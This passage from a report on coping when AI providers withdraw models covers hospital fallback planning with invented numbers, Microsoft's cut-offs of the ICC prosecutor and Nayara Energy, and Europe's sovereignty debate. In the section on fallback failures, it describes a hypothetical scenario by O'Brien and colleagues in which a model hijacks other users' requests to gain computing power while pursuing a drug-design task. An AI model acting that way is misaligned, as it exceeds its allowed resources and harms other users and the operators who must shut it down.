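| List of safety-critical users | Vetting, secure accounts and emergency contacts | The model is unsafe for them too, or the order allows no exceptions |
| Advance notice | An agreed notice period and a quick way to reach customers | The provider must act immediately, or the law forbids a warning |
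| Contract terms | Agreed refunds, data export and help with moving | A government order overrides the contract |
| Copy under local control | Weights, a lasting license, chips and trained staff | The copy becomes outdated, or the hardware breaks |
| Second supplier | A separate contract and regular use | It relies on the same model, cloud company or government |

### How a hospital might get through it

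Suppose a hospital's software sends 500 referral letters a day to a hosted model, which marks the urgent ones. Fifty of the letters are urgent, and the model usually misses one. The provider withdraws the model at 5:30 p.m. on a Friday. These numbers are invented.

The software's requests begin to fail. If it just keeps retrying, letters pile up unread, and staff may not notice until Monday. A better design alerts someone after a few failures and switches to a second company's model.

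The hospital tested that model in the spring and found that it missed four of 50 urgent letters, so nurses read every letter that the fallback marks as not urgent. Of the 500 letters that arrive each day, it marks 60 as urgent. Reading the other 440 at three minutes each takes 22 hours of nursing time, or about three full shifts. Reading all 500 would take 25 hours, so the fallback saves little work, but it immediately moves 46 of the 50 urgent patients to the front of the queue.

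The hospital could probably manage this for a weekend. To keep it up for the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, it would have to take nurses off other work, so its plan should list the work that can wait.

The model may behave differently when it returns, as Fable 5 did with its new classifier, so the hospital should compare it with the fallback on the same letters for a few days before the nurses stop checking. O'Brien and colleagues also want outside testers to examine a repaired model before the provider restores it, which makes the return safer but could make the wait longer.

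### When the fallback fails too

A fallback from the same provider worked in June because the government's order named only two models. Such a fallback would not have helped a contractor affected by the Pentagon's ban, which covered all of Anthropic's products.

A technical fault can also affect several models from one company. In another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and the model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential customers, who still get unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. The security team then shuts the model down completely, so the essential customers lose their protected access too. They can't return to an earlier model because the company won't bring any back until it has checked them for the same behavior.

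A second American supplier protects a customer if one company fails, but the US government could restrict both. In June 2026 it sought limits on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose a hospital uses two suppliers and has a 2% chance each year of losing each one. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.04%. If half the risk to each comes from orders that would stop both, the chance is about 1%, or 25 times as high.

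Forrester warns against simply replacing an American model with a European or Chinese one, because other governments can impose export controls too. But it recommends considering foreign models as backups. A hospital with suppliers in two jurisdictions is safer because a single government is less likely to cut off both, even if neither government is especially reliable.

A local copy removes more of these dependencies. In July 2026 Microsoft and the French AI company Mistral expanded a partnership that lets customers run Mistral's models on their own machines without an internet connection. IO+'s *Microsoft and Mistral deepen ties for European AI sovereignty* (2026) points out that these customers must maintain the hardware, check updates for tampering and keep their own audit records. A small clinic may not have staff who can do this.

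Alliancy's *Microsoft-Mistral* objects that the arrangement remains under the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. That is a serious privacy concern, but different from losing service. A disconnected copy would probably keep working through an order like the one in June, although Microsoft might have to stop supplying updates and support.

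### Two earlier cut-offs by Microsoft

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. That May, Quell's Associated Press article *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025) reported that Khan had lost access to his email and that his bank accounts were frozen. According to Africanews' *US sanctions on ICC prosecutor cripple tribunal's work* (2025), court staff said Microsoft had canceled his email address. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

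It is still unclear who disconnected Khan. Microsoft said it was in touch with the court throughout the process that "resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it never suspended services to the court itself, but this statement doesn't specify who disconnected him. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British members of parliament that the decision was the court's, not Microsoft's, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologized for an inaccuracy in the evidence and asked for a correction. The correction weakens Milward's account, but it isn't an admission that Microsoft made the decision.

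Only Khan is known to have lost his Microsoft account, but the sanctions affected many more people. Africanews reports that contractors and nongovernmental organizations reduced their work for the court because they feared the US authorities, and that the court's lawyers warned American staff they could be arrested if they went home.

Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after European sanctions rather than American ones. The EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Nayara's employees lost access to Outlook and Teams, and the company said it was also locked out of its own data despite having paid for its licenses.

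Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which notified Microsoft of the case on July 28. According to Rediff (2025), Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. The lawsuit may have prompted this, but Microsoft was also in talks with European officials. Nayara claimed that the court had decided in its favor, but the court recorded only that the immediate problem was resolved and that Nayara could return to court if it happened again. The court did not decide whether Microsoft had the right to suspend the services. Nayara maintained that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of the sanctions.

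The suspension could have affected many people outside the company. Nayara had about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. Its refinery cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. The known harm from the software suspension was therefore mostly to Nayara's staff.

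### Do cut-offs drive allies away?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a wider form of this problem in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Networks such as international payments tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because people gain most by joining the network that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny rivals access, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, for example, the payment messaging network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions.

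Using a chokepoint this way also shows everyone else how dependent they are, which gives them a reason to build an alternative. But leaving is hard if the hub remains the best place to do business. If the argument applies to AI, the June order should have led allies to invest in substitutes, while most users stayed with American models until the substitutes improved. AI customers may find it easier to leave than banks do, because a hospital can change models without persuading other hospitals to do the same.

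European politicians quickly called for independence, but many also wanted the models back. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders asked for both on X, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Britain lobbied for an exemption. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reports that leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed giving "trusted partners" a way around the restriction.

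The largest contract that followed, between Microsoft and Mistral, tied the European alternative more closely to an American company. Microsoft agreed to help fund Mistral's data centers, and its president, Brad Smith, promised "continuous and assured access" to AI, according to Observer's *Arthur Mensch’s Mistral Is Europe’s Best Bet for Sovereign A.I* (2026). The data centers will also depend on American hardware because they will use Nvidia's chips. Airbus moved further from American suppliers by hiring the French cloud company Scaleway to host 70 critical applications, LeMagIT's *Mistral AI louera ses GPU Nvidia à Microsoft* reports, but this does not change which AI model it uses.

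New public money also followed. France announced another €655 million for AI on June 16 (Jucan, *Franța face o nouă mutare în „războiul AI*, 2026). In September, Mistral raised €3 billion from investors including the EU and the South Korean company Samsung (mitk.am, *Ինչպես է Էմանուել Մակրոնը Ֆրանսիայի սիրելի արհեստական ինտելեկտին բերել համաշխարհային ասպարեզ*, 2026). The June order may have made this fundraising easier, but Mistral was already expanding. It had committed €1.2 billion to data centers in Sweden in February and borrowed $830 million for one near Paris in March. In August 2025, long before the order, South Korea had also chosen five teams to develop national models.

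The clearest examples of switching came too soon for the order to have been their main cause. On June 16, four days after the order, news broke that French intelligence was dropping the American data-analysis company Palantir over fears of relying on the United States (Digital Journal, *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears*, 2026). The same day, France began giving all state employees its own AI tools and barred them from using ChatGPT (Imperatrice, *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, 2026). Officials must have been preparing a change that large for much longer than four days.

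Most European companies seem to have stayed with American suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites researchers and analysts who say companies still put performance ahead of independence, though more are willing to combine American and local technology. The article appeared while the models were still suspended, which was too early to show slower changes. LeMagIT reported in July that companies were taking a renewed interest in open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The evidence so far shows that the order strengthened an existing effort to find backups, but it does not show that many users left.

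### Would a local model leave defenders worse off?

Christakis calls for less dependence on the United States, but disagrees that Europe is better off without Anthropic's models. European hospitals and banks need the best available tools to find flaws before attackers do. He argues that giving up those tools would leave these institutions weaker, especially if a restriction is temporary.

Researchers disagree about whether Europe can build competitive models. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to develop its own, and Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, who thinks Europe cannot compete with Mythos or Fable. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says Mistral has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks the data centers and electricity to catch up. Röttger would secure access through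 contracts tied to data center investments and back them with trade threats. That might discourage Washington from cutting off Europe, but a contract alone would not keep a model running if the provider had to obey a shutdown order.

A security team can keep a second model as a fallback. Suppose an American model finds 90 of every 100 software flaws, a local one finds 60, and the American model is unavailable for 19 days a year. Over the year, the team would find about 85% of flaws with the American model alone, 60% with the local model alone, and 88% if it used the local model whenever the American one was unavailable. The local model alone would find more flaws than the American model alone only if the American model were unavailable for more than a third of the year.

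The yearly average understates the value of the fallback if attackers strike during those 19 days, when a team with only the American model would have no AI tool. But the fallback needs regular use, because a team that hasn't opened the local model for a year may spend much of an outage getting it to work.
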